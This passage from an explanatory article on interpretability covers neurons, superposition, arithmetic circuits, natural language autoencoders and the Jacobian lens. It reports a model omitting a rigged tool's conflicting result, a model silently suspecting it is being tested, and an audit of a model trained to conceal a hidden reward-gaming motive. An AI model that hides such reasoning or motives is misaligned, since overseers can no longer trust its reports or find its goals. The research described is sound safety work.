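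A loose standard is a problem because people can find something in common between almost any set of things. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic account of the essay, gives the example of a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, which could all be labelled as things Italy makes. To test that label, researchers would have to predict how the neuron responds to new examples, such as Italian shoes and Japanese cars. The V-shape account is better because it also explains which objects its neuron does not respond to. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, says the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

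Nanda also objects that someone can understand part of what a neuron does without knowing what it does in combination with others. In a deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects and a neuron for socks might together be part of a plan to take over the world. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and far more groups of three or more. Cammarata expects the work to become easier as more of a network is explained, because each explanation constrains the others, as in a crossword. This may prove true, but nobody has yet explained enough of a large network to show it.

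Independent work supports studying neurons directly. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a model's processing as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and they traced circuits using neurons alone. This removes one reason to prefer features, though a sparse description is not necessarily a readable one.

The case against superposition is weaker. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that researchers proposed superposition to account for polysemantic neurons and other phenomena, such as the smooth fall of loss with scale. Some overlap is also unavoidable. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons all add to the same running list of 1,600 numbers per token, so their contributions must overlap even if every neuron has a single clear meaning. Later layers can tell these contributions apart only if few are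 present at once or if they are related.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the Qwen3-32B audit preliminary, and has promised a technical companion paper. For now, the essay gives researchers good reason to examine neurons before turning to other units of analysis. But even a correct label for every neuron would not explain how the neurons work together to produce an answer.

### Several explanations of one ability

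Arithmetic is among the most closely studied abilities of language models, and researchers still describe it in different ways. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues studied four open models, including Llama 3 8B, and concluded that they use a "bag of heuristics". Each heuristic is a simple rule that one or more neurons carry out, such as raising the scores of all answers in a range. For 36 + 59, one neuron might favour answers from 90 to 99 and another answers ending in 5. If each adds one point to every answer it favours, only 95 gets two points. On this account, the model has no general procedure for addition and gets a sum right when enough of its rules agree.

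Kantamneni and Tegmark, whose models included the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, found more order. The helix in their account combines the size of a number *a* with its position on several circles:

*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*)  for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The circle with *T* = 10 gives the last digit, and the one with *T* = 100 gives the last two. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced a model's activations for a number with values calculated from this formula, the effect was nearly as large as with real activations. However, they could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers.

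Baeumel and colleagues offer a third account of Llama 3 8B, with separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds.

The three accounts may partly describe the same process. If the model reads the last digit from a circle, we would expect to find a neuron that favours answers ending in 5. But the accounts imply different errors. Rotation should work about equally well for all numbers of a given size, while a collection of rules may have gaps where too few of them apply. Researchers could test the model on sums in these gaps to find out which account is better. Experiments that changed the model's internals support all three accounts, so support from such an experiment does not rule out other explanations.

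Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They borrowed the idea of identifiability from statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if the data allow only one value for it. They trained networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation and check it. One task was exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It has at least two natural descriptions:

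A XOR B = (A or B) and not (A and B)

A XOR B = (A and not B) or (B and not A)

Some researchers look for a circuit that reproduces a behaviour and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues found that many different circuits in one network could do this, and that a single circuit could have many interpretations. For example, a neuron that is active when at least one input is true computes "A or B" if we read high activity as "true", but "neither A nor B" if we read low activity as "true". Other researchers start with an algorithm and search for activations that match it. Here too, several algorithms matched the same network, and one algorithm could match different sets of activations.

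The result shows that the usual tests can be too weak to single out one explanation, even when researchers can examine every possibility. But these networks were tiny, and the result does not show that every explanation of a large model has equally good rivals. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not always need to be unique. If two explanations correctly predict what a model will do and how to change it, an engineer can use either. The choice matters when they make different predictions about something nobody has tested, such as longer sums.

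### Turning activations into text

Natural language autoencoders, in which one copy of a model describes an activation in words and another reconstructs it from the description, avoid having to choose a list of features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score the reconstruction as

1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average activation)

They first trained both copies on summaries of the text the model had been reading, which gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning to reward descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions, which raised the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8. In some early runs without the summaries, the score rose while the text became gibberish, so the reward alone does not ensure readable descriptions. To check the readable descriptions for hidden codes, the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their parts and translated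 them into French. The scores fell only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions correspond to something the model uses. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same couplet about the rabbit. The description at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit, which they changed to a mouse. They converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. About half the time, the couplet then ended with a word other than "rabbit", usually "mouse" or "house". The descriptions therefore capture some, but not all, of what affects the output.

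In another case, the descriptions led to a more detailed explanation. Testers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a calculation tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the tool's different result. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the question.

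Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested in 16% of cases on an evaluation of destructive coding, although it never wrote this down. The figure was 26% on a standard coding benchmark and below 1% in ordinary conversations. Because the model's beliefs can't be observed directly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure fell when they made the test prompts more realistic. It generally did, though some of the differences were small enough to be chance. They use the measure to compare situations, not to estimate how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

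The most practical test was an audit of a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to have a hidden motivation. The model had learned from invented documents that the programs used to score models' answers have 52 odd biases, such as favoring chocolate in recipes, and had learned to satisfy many of these biases while concealing why. An AI agent had to investigate the model and find the common cause of this behavior. Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with natural language autoencoders and less than 3% of the time without them, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

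This is a real improvement on a difficult task, but the agent still failed in most attempts. The autoencoder mainly helped the agent connect the odd behaviours to their cause, and made little difference to how many of them the agent found. The copy that wrote the descriptions started with the misaligned model's weights, so some of what it wrote may have come from its memory of the invented documents and not from the activations it was describing.

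The main danger is that descriptions can include invented details. In the rabbit example, a description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the text. In another example, the model was reading about Korean historical records, and the description named a source that the text never mentioned. False claims remained common throughout training. Descriptions are more reliable about general themes than about details, and claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. But the researchers could establish this only for claims about the text, which they could check. They cannot check claims about what the model is planning in the same way, so they look for confirmation from other methods.

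The method also takes a lot of compute, since it generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes. And a description may indicate that the model has worked out 491 but not how.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens is a simpler tool that reads out single words, using the average effect of small changes in a middle layer's activations. Suppose that increasing one activation by 0.01 raises the model's score for "France" by 0.03 on one prompt and by 0.01 on another. The rates of change are 3 and 1, with an average of 2. Calculating such an average for every activation in the layer gives a list of numbers *v*, and the strength of "France" on a new prompt is

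*v*₁*h*₁ + *v*₂*h*₂ + *v*₃*h*₃ + …

where the *h* are the layer's activations on that prompt. A Jacobian is the mathematical term for a table of such rates of change. Averaging over many prompts removes connections that hold only in a particular context. In a British text about the Napoleonic Wars, for instance, activations for "enemy" might raise the score for "France", but they would not do so in general.

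Astral Codex Ten describes how Anthropic tested the lens. When Claude had to name the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, the lens showed "France", although neither the question nor the answer contained that word. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the activations, the model answered as if the country were China. This is the same kind of evidence as the swap from Texas to California, but did not require a transcoder with millions of features. The researchers also found that when they asked Claude what it was thinking about, it tended to name the concepts the lens showed, including ones they had inserted.

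To discard the noisiest data, Ayonrinde and Lindsey group similar activations, calculate a separate Jacobian for each group, and combine them with learned weights. The lens has a more fundamental limit because it finds concepts by their tendency to make the model say a particular word. It may miss processing that is not closely tied to any word, such as the estimate that a sum is "near 92". It also does not show how the model got from the Eiffel Tower to France.

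### What models can do and what researchers have explained

Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. Researchers have mostly explained how models do short tasks, such as adding two numbers, closing a quotation mark, combining two facts or choosing a rhyme. The best accounts of these tasks predict what happens when researchers change the model, but most are incomplete, and some compete with other explanations.

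Meanwhile, AI systems are doing original mathematics. An unreleased version of Claude made progress on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the zeros of a function closely connected with prime numbers. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros satisfy it. According to Anthropic, Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2%.

Nobody appears to have published an account of how a model's internal processing produced an advanced proof. The closest work concerns general habits of reasoning. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) found directions in the activations of small reasoning models that can be used to make the models more or less likely to backtrack or express uncertainty. This shows that some of these habits have simple internal representations, but not how a model detects that a line of argument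 has failed or produces a better one.

Explaining a large model's reasoning with attribution graphs would be very slow. Each graph explains the choice of one token, and a model may write 100,000 tokens of reasoning on a hard problem. Even at one hour per graph, a researcher would need about 50 years of full-time work to explain them all. Automated tools could reduce the time, and many tokens are probably unimportant. But a complete set of graphs would still explain the tokens one at a time, while the idea behind a proof may develop over thousands of them. In systems that combine many models, part of the explanation also lies in what the models write to one another, which a graph of any single model would leave out.
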